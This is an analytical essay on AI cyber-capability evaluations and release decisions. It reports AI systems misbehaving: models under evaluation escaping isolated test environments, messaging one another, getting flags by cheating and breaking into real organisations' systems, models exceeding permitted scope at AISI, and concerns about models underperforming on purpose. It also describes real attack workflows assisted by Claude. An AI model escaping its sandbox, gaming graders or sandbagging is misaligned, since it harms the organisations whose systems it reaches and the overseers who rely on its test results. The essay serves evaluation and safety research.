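A model might also underperform on purpose. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, wrote in the GPT-5.3-Codex card that its findings "may reduce confidence in safety arguments that rely primarily on inability". Those findings came from tests of sabotage in AI research, not from cyber tests.

### Faulty tasks and undeserved passes

Failing an impossible task is not evidence that a model lacks capability. ExploitGym, a test of exploit writing, has 898 tasks, and some may have no known solution. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the tasks had not been solved by any of the company's models by July 2026. If all 198 were impossible, the highest achievable score would be 78%, and a developer that cleared models scoring below 80% would clear every model, however dangerous. A working solution for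 each task would show that none of them is impossible.

A model can also fail a task that is possible to complete before it reaches the part that tests the intended skill. When AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, the model could not complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial control systems. It got stuck in the ordinary office network that comes first, so AISI did not conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems.

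Other faults let a model pass without the skill. OpenAI draws its CTF challenges from public sources, and people often post solutions online. When Wallace and colleagues gave gpt-oss a web browser, they used o3 to list sites with solutions and blocked them. They also blocked pages that contained a challenge's flag or, in most cases, its name. They saw no cheating through the browser. Blocking websites doesn't help if the model already saw the solutions in training, which is one reason to use private challenges.

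In the Cyber Range, GPT-5.3-Codex's first pass on EDR Evasion depended on a shortcut, and the model failed once OpenAI closed it. In another scenario, HTTPS Oracle, the model was supposed to exploit a weakness in a server's encryption but instead found the password in log traffic. After OpenAI fixed this, the model found the intended weakness, which showed that it had the required skill.

An undeserved pass is normally the safer error in a rule-out test, but not when the model that passed becomes the standard for judging others. A developer might clear a new model because it scores below an older one already judged safe. If leaked solutions raised the older model's score, the new model would look weaker by comparison than it is.

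### Retraining the model before release

Wallace and colleagues made a comparison of this kind before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025. Gpt-oss is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and train it further. Testing only the released version would have missed what attackers could train it to do.

The researchers imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who couldn't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They played this role themselves, training gpt-oss on 264 CTF challenges with OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods, which reward a model for succeeding. They used a separate public set of challenges to decide when to stop training, and kept the professional-level CTFs for the final test.

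The training raised the score on professional CTFs slightly, by less than the margin of error, and the score stayed below that of o3, which OpenAI had judged to be well below High. On five cyber ranges, four easy and one medium, every model scored zero unless the researchers gave it hints. The ranges therefore could not show whether the trained model was weaker than o3, but failing even the easy ones was a strong sign that both lacked the skills for an autonomous attack.

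Wallace and colleagues also tried training gpt-oss on successful runs by another model, having it choose among several possible next steps, and giving it more attempts. None of these methods would have brought it to o3's level. They estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional CTFs. They thought that making this many attempts might be practical for a well-funded attacker working offline but would deter one trying to stay hidden on a live system.

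In their view, the gains were small because gpt-oss already had extensive training in using tools and mostly failed for general reasons, namely misjudging time limits, mishandling tools and abandoning promising approaches. Browsing didn't help much either. The retrained model didn't try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing turned up useful information in only 4%.

This was a much more serious attempt at elicitation than running the released model a few times, and it supported OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. But it only estimates the worst case. The training set was small and contained no previously unknown flaws in real software, and the harness was basic. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have reached the model's full ability. The finding that retraining adds little may also not hold for a model with less training in tool use.

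Improvements in testing methods are a bigger problem for open-weight models. A developer that keeps its weights private can retest a model when better methods appear and add safeguards if the old result no longer holds. With an open-weight model, attackers can apply each new method to the copies they already have. A developer therefore needs a wider margin between the model's best score and the danger line before it publishes the weights. Wallace and colleagues add that if each release is compared only with existing models, open-weight models could reach High through a series of small steps.

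### When test runs reached real systems

Thorough elicitation makes testing more dangerous because it requires long runs with reduced safeguards, good tools and sometimes internet access. In July 2026, OpenAI models under internal cyber evaluation escaped their isolated environment and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI attributes the incident mainly to runs with very large amounts of reasoning. The models had found a way to exchange messages, and 93% of the tasks they discussed were among the 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. High limits on reasoning and tasks without solutions had encouraged the models to keep looking for other ways to succeed.

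The intrusion did not improve the models' scores. Most of those involved had already got the correct flags by cheating, and OpenAI's grader did not check how they got them. The scores therefore included undeserved passes. Only records of the models' actions showed that they could break into real companies' systems.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error in Irregular's test environment had left them connected. The models had their usual safety training but ran without the classifiers that detect and block misuse of the released versions.

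In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed a similar error in Irregular's tests of its models, and an incident at AISI with a different cause. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access so that models could find tools as a human attacker would. It identified 19 events in which models went beyond the permitted scope, two of them involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that Claude Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in AISI's testing. AISI found no real-world harm from that model's actions, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*.

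Both companies changed how they test. OpenAI said it was isolating test environments more strictly, restricting internet access and spending more on monitoring its models' reasoning. It also planned to review how it agrees on scope, monitoring and stop conditions with outside testers. Reuters reported that Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models for several weeks and briefly halted internal ones before resuming with new safeguards. These include a real-time classifier. Anthropic has also added a deliberately misconfigured CTF with no permitted solution, to see how a model behaves when it cannot succeed within the rules.

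These precautions are necessary, but they can weaken a rule-out. A model without internet access lacks a resource that most attackers have, and a monitor may stop a run that would have succeeded. Testers should report interrupted runs separately instead of counting them as failures. They can also make the test more realistic by supplying offline copies of the tools and documents an attacker would download.

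### What to report with a negative result

AISI asks evaluators to disclose the limits they set, so that readers can distinguish a weak model from a restrictive test. McFadyen and colleagues want them to report scores across a range of budgets and to justify the other choices in the test's design. The problems described above suggest a fuller list. A developer that says its model failed should state:

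- which version it tested, which safeguards were active, how often the model refused and how the scoring treated refusals
- the harness, tools and internet access, and whether models used for comparison had the same
- the limits on tokens, turns, time and cost, with scores at several budgets and whether they were still rising at the highest
- the number of attempts at each task and how many succeeded
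- how it knows that each task has a solution, and which tasks it left out or changed
- how it checked for leaked solutions and shortcuts, and the score with and without the passes they produced
- why attempts failed, with separate counts for tool errors, exhausted budgets, interrupted runs and apparent lack of skill
- what further training it tried and, for an open-weight model, what resources it assumed an attacker would have

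The GPT-5.3-Codex card reports how many times OpenAI ran each test, which scenarios it patched, and the turn limit and harnesses in Irregular's tests. It gives no token limits for OpenAI's own three cyber tests and does not show whether scores were still rising when runs ended. Those omissions matter less for GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI treated as High anyway, than for GPT-5.2-Codex, whose lower rating depended on a failure that a larger budget might have reversed.

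## Can a model help attackers without passing these tests?

Even a clear failure on a well-run test is reassuring only if attackers need the skill the test measures. Anthropic calls consistent success on pwn tasks a likely minimum requirement for meaningful help with cyber operations. Yet in 2025 a state-sponsored group and a criminal carried out real intrusions using Claude models that probably did not meet that requirement.

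### Two campaigns in 2025

A criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to steal data from organisations and threaten to publish it. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), the campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. Claude Code scanned thousands of VPN endpoints, the gateways staff use to log in remotely, and identified vulnerable ones. Inside a network, it located important servers, collected credentials, and advised on how to gain privileges and reach more machines. It altered a tunnelling program to evade Windows Defender and disguised malicious files as Microsoft tools. It also used the victims' stolen financial data to decide how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. Demands usually ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, but were occasionally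 higher.

The criminal gave Claude Code a file of preferred attack methods and a cover story about authorised security testing. Anthropic later wrote that the intrusions started from compromised VPNs, but did not say whether Claude had exploited a flaw to compromise them. Anthropic's accounts differ on who was in charge. In August it said that Claude made both tactical and strategic decisions, and in November it said that people were "very much in the loop".

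Anthropic's November 2025 report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, focuses on a Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. People chose the targets, then software the group had built split each attack into small jobs that looked harmless in isolation and passed them to several instances of Claude.

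Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude scanned a target, found a flaw that let outsiders make the server send requests on their behalf, wrote an exploit and tested it. This work and the break-in that followed took one to four hours. A person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. People also authorised the use of stolen credentials and decided which data to take.

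Nearly all the tools were open-source programs that security testers already use, such as network scanners and password crackers. The group's own code mostly connected these tools to Claude. Claude's main weakness was unreliable reporting. It reported credentials that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic considers this unreliability an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

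### Which models, and how well they had scored

Anthropic does not name the model used in either campaign, but the dates narrow the possibilities. The company identified the extortion campaign in June 2025, when its newest models were Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. It detected the espionage campaign in mid-September, after releasing Claude Opus 4.1 and shortly before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5.

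None of the likely candidates had a published record of consistent success on pwn tasks. Opus 4 solved five of nine and Sonnet 4 solved three of nine, with 30 attempts at each task. The older Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved five of 13. Anthropic published no pwn score for Opus 4.1, which it judged not notably more capable than Opus 4. Unless Opus 4.1 was much better at these tasks than that judgement implies, a model that had not mastered them did most of the hands-on work in a state espionage campaign.

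This is strong evidence against using pwn tasks as a minimum requirement, but it doesn't show that attackers can do without exploitation. Claude did find and exploit flaws for GTG-1002. The flaw Anthropic describes is typical of web applications, and Anthropic already regarded web exploitation as more forgiving than other kinds. A model can evidently exploit web flaws well enough to break into real organisations while still struggling to exploit compiled programs.

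The cases are weaker evidence about uplift, because nobody knows how well the attackers would have done without Claude. If people did only 10% to 20% of the work, the same staff could in principle run five to ten times as many operations. That is an upper limit, because it assumes they would otherwise have done everything Claude did by hand, including the useless parts. The 10% to 20% figure is Anthropic's own estimate, and outsiders have no logs to check it against.

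### Software that supplies the missing skill

A pwn task requires the model to do everything itself with general tools, but an attacker can write software for the steps the model does badly. *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) measured how much difference this makes.

They built 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines. The attacker had to steal data in ten of them and gain full control of key machines in the other 30. They first tried existing systems in which a model types its own commands. The best of these used Claude Sonnet 4 with a prompt that a security expert helped write, and it reached a target in only three of the 40 networks.

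This is because, according to the logs, 47% to 90% of the system's actions were irrelevant to the attack, depending on the model and the network, and the models carried out 6% to 41% of the relevant ones incorrectly. For example, Sonnet 4 tried to write an exploit for a well-known flaw in Apache Struts, a framework for web applications, and got it wrong, which is the kind of failure a rule-out test is meant to detect.

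Incalmo, the system Singer and colleagues built, takes this work away from the model. The model only plans, choosing among five broad tasks: scan a network, move to another machine, gain privileges, search for information and copy data out. Conventional software then carries out the task, for example by finding a matching exploit in a library and running it. Other components record information found during the attack, identify possible routes to a target and keep control of captured machines.

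With this layer, Sonnet 4 reached a target in 37 of the 40 networks. The table compares the two arrangements over five attempts at each network.

| Result | Networks, Sonnet 4 typing commands | Networks, Sonnet 4 with Incalmo |
|---|---|---|
| Reached a target at least once | 3 | 37 |
| Reached a target in all five attempts | 0 | 28 |
| Reached every target over the five attempts | 0 | 9 |

The middle row is relevant to the requirement that a model succeed consistently. Sonnet 4 never succeeded in all five attempts on a network by itself, but it did so in 28 networks once software handled the details. A developer that cleared the model because its success was inconsistent would have relied on a weakness that an attacker could overcome with software. Successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15 in model fees.

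The choice of model mattered surprisingly little. Singer and colleagues ran Incalmo on ten of the networks with ten models from three companies, and each model succeeded on six to nine networks. Even Claude Haiku 3.5, a small and older model, did well. Models of quite different ability performed similarly with the software's help, which weakens the case for using pwn tasks as a proxy for general ability.

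The models also lacked skills other than exploit writing. In another version, Singer and colleagues removed the five broad tasks and gave the models 19 ready-made smaller actions, one of which exploited Apache Struts. Even with this working exploit, all ten models failed to assemble the steps into an attack in any of the ten networks. A test of exploitation alone would therefore have missed much of what held these models back and much of what the software made up for.

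It is harder to say how much of the danger comes from the model. Singer and colleagues also tried Caldera, an automated attack tool with over 1,000 actions and no language model, and it failed in the same ten networks, which suggests that the model's planning was important. But Caldera differs from Incalmo in many ways, and none of their comparisons replaces the model inside Incalmo with a simple script. If a script could plan nearly as well, most of the danger would come from Incalmo's software, and the model would provide little uplift to someone who already had that software.

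The networks also contained only known flaws and had no defenders. Incalmo can replace exploitation skill when someone has already written the exploit, but its library doesn't help with undiscovered flaws.

However, known flaws can be enough for a very serious attack. One of the test networks is modeled on the 2017 breach of the credit bureau Equifax. The real attackers used a flaw that had been public for two months, found passwords in plain text on a web server, and took sensitive data from 48 databases. In the simulation, Incalmo with Sonnet 4 followed much the same route. The first web server it captured was a dead end, but the second held credentials for the databases. Incalmo could take the data from all 48 in 54 minutes.

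The Equifax breach is also a problem for OpenAI's incident analysis, in which OpenAI found that every severe attack required proficiency at discovering advanced exploits. The Equifax attackers used a published flaw, so they did not have to discover one. OpenAI has not said whether this breach was among its incidents, or whether it counts using a published flaw as the same skill.

Attackers don't have to build such software from scratch. Singer and colleagues published their code, and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) warns that public frameworks such as PentAGI reproduce much of what GTG-1002 built. Anthropic has also tested models with supporting software, and its system card for Claude Opus 4 lists "cyber-harness network challenges" separately from the pwn tasks. The results of those challenges are more relevant to a rule-out than the pwn results when the assumed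 attacker can program.

### Help that needs no exploit

Attacks also involve much work besides breaking into software. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) look for danger by considering how much time, labour and expertise each stage of an attack takes and how hard it is to repeat against many targets. AI could make the most difference at stages that are demanding for people but easy for a model.

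The Google DeepMind researchers drew on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with other incident records, to select typical attack patterns such as phishing, malware and attacks that overload a service. They compare the collection to the basket of goods that economists use to track inflation. Exploit development is only one of the resource-intensive stages they identify within these attacks, along with vulnerability research and sophisticated social engineering.

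Suppose, for illustration, that writing exploits takes 20% of the labour in an attack. A model that can't write exploits but halves the rest of the work cuts the total by 40%, while a model that does all the exploit writing and nothing else cuts it by 20%. The first model would fail every pwn task but still be more useful to an attacker who can write exploits. It would not help an attacker who can't, because the attack would never get past that step.

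Rodriguez and colleagues turned the expensive stages into 50 new challenges and gave them to an experimental version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had 30 commands to solve each one. It solved 12. Its success varied widely by skill:

| Skill | Challenges solved |
|---|---|
| Avoiding detection and attribution | 40% |
| Developing malware | 30% |
| Gathering information | 11% |
| Exploiting vulnerabilities | 6% |

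The model did worst at the skill that pwn tasks measure. A developer that tested only that skill would have missed that the model was relatively good at staying hidden. That strength was limited, however. In one challenge, the model had to search a large file system without setting off a detector. It succeeded in 50% of attempts when it could see how the detector worked and 5% when it could not. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that the model could neither carry out a whole attack nor significantly assist with a high-impact one.

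These results date from early 2025, so they are little guide to what current models can do, and the pattern may not hold either. In Irregular's tests a year later, GPT-5.3-Codex did better at vulnerability research than at evading defences, the reverse of the earlier order. The two sets of tests are not directly comparable, but they give no reason to assume that exploitation is always the first or last skill a model acquires.

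*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 560 (67%) had used Claude to develop malware, and 65% had used it to hide or disguise files and code. Only 54 (6.5%) had used it for lateral movement, or spreading from one machine to others in a network.

Those 54 accounts scored higher than average on Anthropic's measure of risk (56.4 against 46.8 out of 100). The users' technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the risk score. GTG-1002 received the maximum score, although dozens of medium-risk accounts used at least as wide a range of techniques. Guru and colleagues attribute its score to the way it chained the techniques together, which Incalmo's software also helps a model to do. However, the risk score partly reflects Anthropic's judgement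 about which activities are worrying, and the sample includes only attackers whom Anthropic caught and could describe in detail.

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes several cases in which attackers had little need for exploits. It attributes a series of thefts to suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding payment. Most of these intrusions began with stolen credentials. One operator downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and access keys that developers had left inside. In another case, the attackers used one stolen developer token to gain full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. An affiliate that specialised in reaching companies through their suppliers collected login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work.

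Most of these attacks didn't depend on skill at exploitation, but the attackers had stronger models than those of mid-2025, so the cases don't show what they would have achieved with a model that is bad at it. In other cases in the same report, attackers did use the model to find or exploit vulnerabilities. A Chinese-speaking group had Claude search the software of network appliances around the clock, and one of its workflows produced more than a dozen possible new vulnerabilities in a month. A lone activist used Claude to develop an exploit for an undocumented flaw in WordPress and took over at least four websites. Anthropic still considers the risk greater across the whole course of an attack than in exploit development.

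Anthropic tries to judge uplift in these cases by how much faster, wider and deeper the attackers could work, but it has no comparison group. A controlled trial could test the minimum requirement directly. Two similar groups would attempt the same intrusion with standard tools and exploit libraries, and one group would also have a model that fails pwn tasks. If that group did clearly better, the requirement would be false for that kind of attacker. A developer would have much better grounds for relying on the requirement if both groups did equally well.

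### Severe campaigns and ordinary crime

OpenAI has a good reply to much of this, because its thresholds are not meant to cover every crime involving a model. It derived its three skills from incidents that caused severe harm, and its High level concerns models that remove the obstacles to scaling up cyber operations. Evidence that a weaker model helped an extortionist is consistent with both the choice of skills and the definition of High.

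The extortion campaign was small by this standard. If all 17 organisations had received a demand for $500,000, the total would have been $8.5 million. Anthropic's financial bar for a catastrophe is hundreds of billions of dollars, and more than 20,000 such campaigns would be needed for the ransom demands to reach $200 billion. Ransoms understate the harm to people whose medical records are stolen, but the campaign was still far below the bar.

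The espionage campaign is harder to dismiss. OpenAI counts a model as High if it automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, and Claude did most of the tactical work against large technology companies and governments. Claude could still be placed below that level because people approved each escalation, its findings needed checking, and only a handful of about 30 targets had confirmed intrusions. Anthropic does not describe the victims' defences, so outsiders cannot judge how hardened they were. OpenAI first treated one of its models as High in February 2026, about five months after Anthropic detected the campaign. One case does not prove that the threshold was too high, but a new analysis of severe incidents should include it.

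Anthropic cannot rely on the same distinction, because its stated requirement applies to models that "meaningfully assist in cyber operations", with no mention of severity. Both campaigns were cyber operations. Anthropic wrote of the extortion case that AI assistance lets a single operator achieve the impact of an entire criminal team, which is surely meaningful assistance. In November 2025, it disclosed the espionage campaign and also repeated the pwn rationale unchanged in its card for Claude Opus 4.5.

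Anthropic's broader conclusion, that the Claude 4 models did not show catastrophically risky cyber capabilities, holds up better because neither campaign was a catastrophe. But the pwn tasks provide little support for that conclusion, because the premise connecting them to it was too broad. It has to be supported by other evidence, such as the models' trouble with long plans and their unreliable reports.

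### Where exploitation skill is still necessary

A model needs exploitation skill when an attack requires an exploit that is not already available and that the attacker cannot write. How much a failed pwn test rules out therefore depends on the attacker, the target and how much the model must do alone.

| Situation | Who or what can supply the exploit | What failure on pwn tasks rules out |
|---|---|---|
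| A novice attacks a fully updated system without stolen credentials | Only the model | Most help with breaking in through a software flaw |
| A novice attacks a system with a published flaw | An exploit library | Little, if the model can direct the library |
| An attacker already has working credentials | Nobody needs to, at least for entry | Little |
| An expert team attacks a well-defended organisation | The team | Help with new exploits, but not with the rest of the work |
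| A model acts alone, with general tools, against a fully updated system | Only the model | Entry through a software flaw, and whatever depends on it |

The first and last rows are the cases where Anthropic's argument works. Even there, pwn tasks cover only one kind of exploitation, so a developer would need a separate test for web flaws. The first row also assumes that the novice cannot buy an exploit or trick an employee into giving up a password. Within these limits, a developer whose model fails could reasonably claim that it won't enable an unskilled person to break into a fully updated system through a new flaw in compiled software. This is useful to know, but it would not have ruled out either of the 2025 campaigns.

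## Release decisions once models pass

When a model passes a rule-out test, its developer can no longer use that test to argue that the model is too weak to be dangerous. The developer can assume that the model has the capability and restrict it, look for a harder test that the model still fails, or make a judgement from other evidence. In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as having High cyber capability and used a harder test to rule out Critical, the next level up. Anthropic has relied more on judgement.

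### Safeguards for models rated High

OpenAI supplied GPT-5.3-Codex with a sandbox that limits what the coding agent can do on a user's computer. By default, the agent has no network access and can edit files only in the project it is working on. OpenAI says that cutting off the network reduces the risk of data theft and of prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions for the agent on a web page or in a file. These defaults protect users from outsiders and from the agent's mistakes, but they do little to stop a malicious user, who can turn network access back on.

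To stop malicious users, OpenAI has to monitor what people do with its models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the safeguards in place by July, when the company released three more models rated High: Sol, the flagship, and the less capable Terra and Luna. OpenAI trains the models to refuse harmful requests. Classifiers monitor the internal activity of Sol and Terra and can stop an unsafe answer partway through. Other systems scan certain conversations and look for patterns across conversations. OpenAI says that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. The safeguards also block some legitimate users, so ChatGPT and Codex let them retry with a less capable model.

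OpenAI's case for these safeguards resembles the case for a rule-out test. Severe harm requires a chain of successful steps, so an attacker who gets past the safeguards at one step should still fail at another. How well this works depends on how often an attacker can try. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an attack needs five pieces of help and each request has a 10% chance of getting past the safeguards. An attacker who can ask only once for each piece has a 0.001% chance of getting all five. With 20 tries for each piece, the chance rises to 52%. If each blocked request also has a 50% chance of getting the attacker permanently banned, the chance falls to about 0.02%, even with unlimited requests.

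A ban has this effect only if the attacker cannot open another account, so identity checks matter. OpenAI uses them mainly to decide who may use a less restricted model. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes two levels of access for approved defenders. Daybreak Blue offers general-purpose models, including Sol, for work such as reviewing code and analysing malware. Daybreak Red offers models trained specifically for security work, such as testing whether a flaw can be exploited. The National CIO Review's *Daybreak Blue and Red Give Defenders New Access to Frontier AI* reports that the programme requires approval and identity verification, and that OpenAI monitors and restricts use.

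The levels differ greatly in practice. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber, the Daybreak Red model, responded to 95% of test requests for advanced work such as chaining exploits or bypassing a login, compared with 1.5% for Sol and 2% for the Daybreak Blue version. OpenAI rated both Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber High, so the rating alone does not determine how much help a user can get.

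An attacker who takes over an approved customer's account bypasses the identity check. This is a realistic concern because many of the thefts Anthropic described in September 2026 began with stolen credentials. OpenAI plans for compromised trusted accounts.

### How OpenAI ruled out Critical

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cyber if, without human intervention, it can find zero-day flaws (ones the software's makers do not yet know about) in many hardened critical systems and write working exploits for them at every level of severity. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

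OpenAI's existing tests could not separate High from Critical cyber capability. Most of its original CTF challenges were fully saturated, so for the GPT-5.6 card it assembled 63 harder ones that GPT-5.3-Codex had rarely solved even with a large computing budget. Sol scored 96.7% on them, so the new set was already saturated in the first card to report it. The score at least shows that nearly all the challenges can be solved, which was uncertain because OpenAI had chosen ones that an earlier model usually failed.

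OpenAI tested for Critical capability with VulnLMP, which gives the model access to widely used, hardened software, including browsers, and a harness that can keep many lines of investigation going for long periods. The model has to decide where to look, build its own tools, discard misleading crashes and try to turn a real flaw into an exploit. A crash counts only as a lead, and the model gets stronger credit only for results that a separate verifier can confirm.

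Sol searched for several days and found credible memory flaws in hardened software. It could partly control some of them, including one that GPT-5.5 had used only to crash a program. But it never produced a complete working exploit against a real target. OpenAI thought Sol searched widely enough but lacked judgement about which leads deserved more work and how to turn a crash into something an attacker could use.

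This was strong evidence against the first route to Critical. That route requires exploits in many hardened systems, and Sol did not produce one, despite a large computing budget and supervision that redirected its searches. The test also had an unusually clear standard, because a single working exploit would have undermined the rule-out. However, OpenAI does not say how many software projects it used or how many runs it made. If a model had a 10% chance of success on each of ten independent projects, it would still fail on all ten about 35% of the time.

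VulnLMP is weaker evidence about the second route, because it does not test whether a model can plan and carry out an attack on an organisation. OpenAI said Sol and Terra could not complete autonomous attacks on hardened targets in its testing, but VulnLMP was the only test OpenAI listed under Critical. Later that month, OpenAI models under evaluation broke into systems at Hugging Face. The incident involved the kind of behaviour that VulnLMP does not test, though it does not prove that the rating was wrong, since those systems may not have counted as hardened.

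OpenAI applied Sol's result to Terra and Luna, reasoning that they were smaller and did worse on tests such as the CTFs. The Frontier Model Forum calls this a relative capability assessment. It saves a lot of testing, but any error in the judgement about Sol carries over to the other two models.

### Astra reaches Critical

On 7 August, about four weeks after releasing Sol, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical for a forthcoming model, Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company had reached this conclusion the night before, based on evaluations over the previous few days and expert assessments. OpenAI published no scores at that point.

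The announcement had consequences before any release, because OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for a Critical model even during internal use. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. It also strengthened protection of the model's weights, restricted network and tool access, and began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent, including during training. A rule-out test run only just before release would come too late to inform decisions like these.

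OpenAI released Astra on 3 September and rated it Critical. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the company believes Astra meets the threshold, which is a stronger claim than the one in August. OpenAI had also changed most of its tests since July.

| Test | What the model has to do | Role in the July card | Role in the September card |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF challenges | Exploit planted flaws | Threshold for High | Retired as saturated |
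| CVE-Bench | Attack web applications | Threshold for High | Retired as saturated |
| VulnLMP | Search real software for exploitable flaws | Threshold for Critical | Retired in favour of other tests |
| ExploitBench | Exploit known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine | Information only | Evidence for the Critical rating |
| ExploitGym | Exploit known flaws in several kinds of software | Information only | Evidence for the Critical rating |
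| SEC-Bench Pro | Find flaws in JavaScript engines | Information only | Evidence for the Critical rating |
| SRE-Bench | Reverse engineer programs without their source code | Not listed | Evidence for the Critical rating |
| Sandbox Bench | Exploit software like that in OpenAI's own systems | Not listed | Evidence for the Critical rating |

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried, but OpenAI suspects the score is inflated. In one task, the model could not exploit the flaw it had been given, so it recalled and used a different published flaw. An undeserved pass matters more here than in a rule-out because OpenAI was claiming the model has the capability.

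OpenAI therefore built another version of the benchmark from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra took control of the target program far more often than Sol and used far fewer tokens. It also discovered two previously unknown flaws and used them in its exploits. On Sandbox Bench, where all but one of the 22 flaws were zero-days, Astra succeeded on ten targets and Sol on one. On SRE-Bench, Astra solved 99.2% of the challenges in at least one of four attempts, compared with 68.7% for Sol, so the benchmark was already close to saturation in the first card to report it.

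The strongest evidence came from attacks on real software in a laboratory. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, source code, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 subagents (copies of the model working on parts of the problem). The experts could supervise the work for safety and check the results, but not suggest ideas or steer the research.

- In a browser, Astra found several unknown flaws and chained them into an exploit that escaped the browser's sandbox. The first success took 29 hours, but the experts then found that this build lacked some of the protections in the public version. They asked Astra to adapt the exploit to the public version, which took it another 12 hours.
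- In the kernel of a hardened operating system, Astra found several unknown flaws and wrote a working exploit within 12 hours. The exploit raised the privileges of someone who could already run programs on the machine, so an attacker would have needed another way in.

Either result would have undermined OpenAI's rule-out for Sol. But OpenAI did not report how Sol would have done with the same tools and subagents, so these attacks alone do not show how much of the improvement came from the model rather than the set-up.

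Astra's results do not clearly meet the written definition of Critical. One browser and one kernel are not "many" critical systems, even if the benchmarks suggest that the skill extends further. A strict reader could have placed Astra just below Critical. OpenAI chose the more cautious reading, which is reasonable when underrating a model could lead to serious harm, but it did so as a matter of judgement and not because a score had reached a threshold.

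### Irregular's tests on real systems

Irregular also moved beyond planted flaws with its FrontierCyber suite, which tests whether a model can find and exploit vulnerabilities in real software and hardware. Irregular ran Astra and Sol on this suite and on a test of long attacks.

| Test | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, challenges solved | 86 of 226 (38%) | 34 of 226 (15%) |
| FrontierCyber, Elite challenges solved | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
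| CyScenarioBench, challenges solved at least once | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| CyScenarioBench, average success rate | 59% | 27% |

Astra's successes included zero-days affecting browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. One let an outsider read and change any data in a widely used database system without logging in. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's browser and kernel results. The two groups may have used different targets, computing budgets or definitions of "hardened". Irregular ran its tests without internet access, while OpenAI gave Astra web access.

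Success against real software is much easier to interpret than success on a CTF. If a model breaks into a current browser, nobody has to argue that the task resembles a real attack. Failure is harder to interpret, because testers may not know whether a product contains a flaw the model could have found. Seven failures are also a small sample. If the Elite challenges were a random sample of real software targets, a model with a success rate of up to about 35% would fail all seven at least 5% of the time.

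Testers who find new vulnerabilities in real systems also have to report them to the software's makers and keep the details secret until there is a fix. Each fix changes the test, so scores from different dates are harder to compare. A CTF stays the same, but its solutions can leak into training data.

On Irregular's shorter challenges, Astra averaged 100% on both vulnerability research and simulated network attacks but only 52% on evading defences, about the same as GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex. The mix of challenges may have changed since those models were tested, but evasion seems to be one skill on which models have not saturated Irregular's tests. OpenAI could have tried to base a new rule-out on the evasion score by arguing that severe attacks require stealth, but neither route in the definition of Critical mentions stealth, and an attack that spreads quickly enough could do great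 damage even if defenders see it.

### The same rating and different access

OpenAI released Astra to the public despite its Critical rating and described it as the company's most capable broadly deployed model. OpenAI's case for release depended on safeguards. It trained Astra to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, and to refuse more requests from users flagged as high-risk. It also monitors Astra's reasoning and actions whenever the model uses tools.

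OpenAI planned these safeguards around three catastrophic scenarios: an exploit that spreads by itself through widely used software, disruption of industrial control systems or other critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the financial system with multibillion-dollar consequences. For each, it asked whether Astra reduces the expertise, time, cost or effort an attacker needs. This comes closer to measuring uplift than the earlier search for skills that every attack requires. OpenAI also considered harm Astra might cause by acting without authorisation. A test of inability cannot rule out such harm once the model is able to attack.

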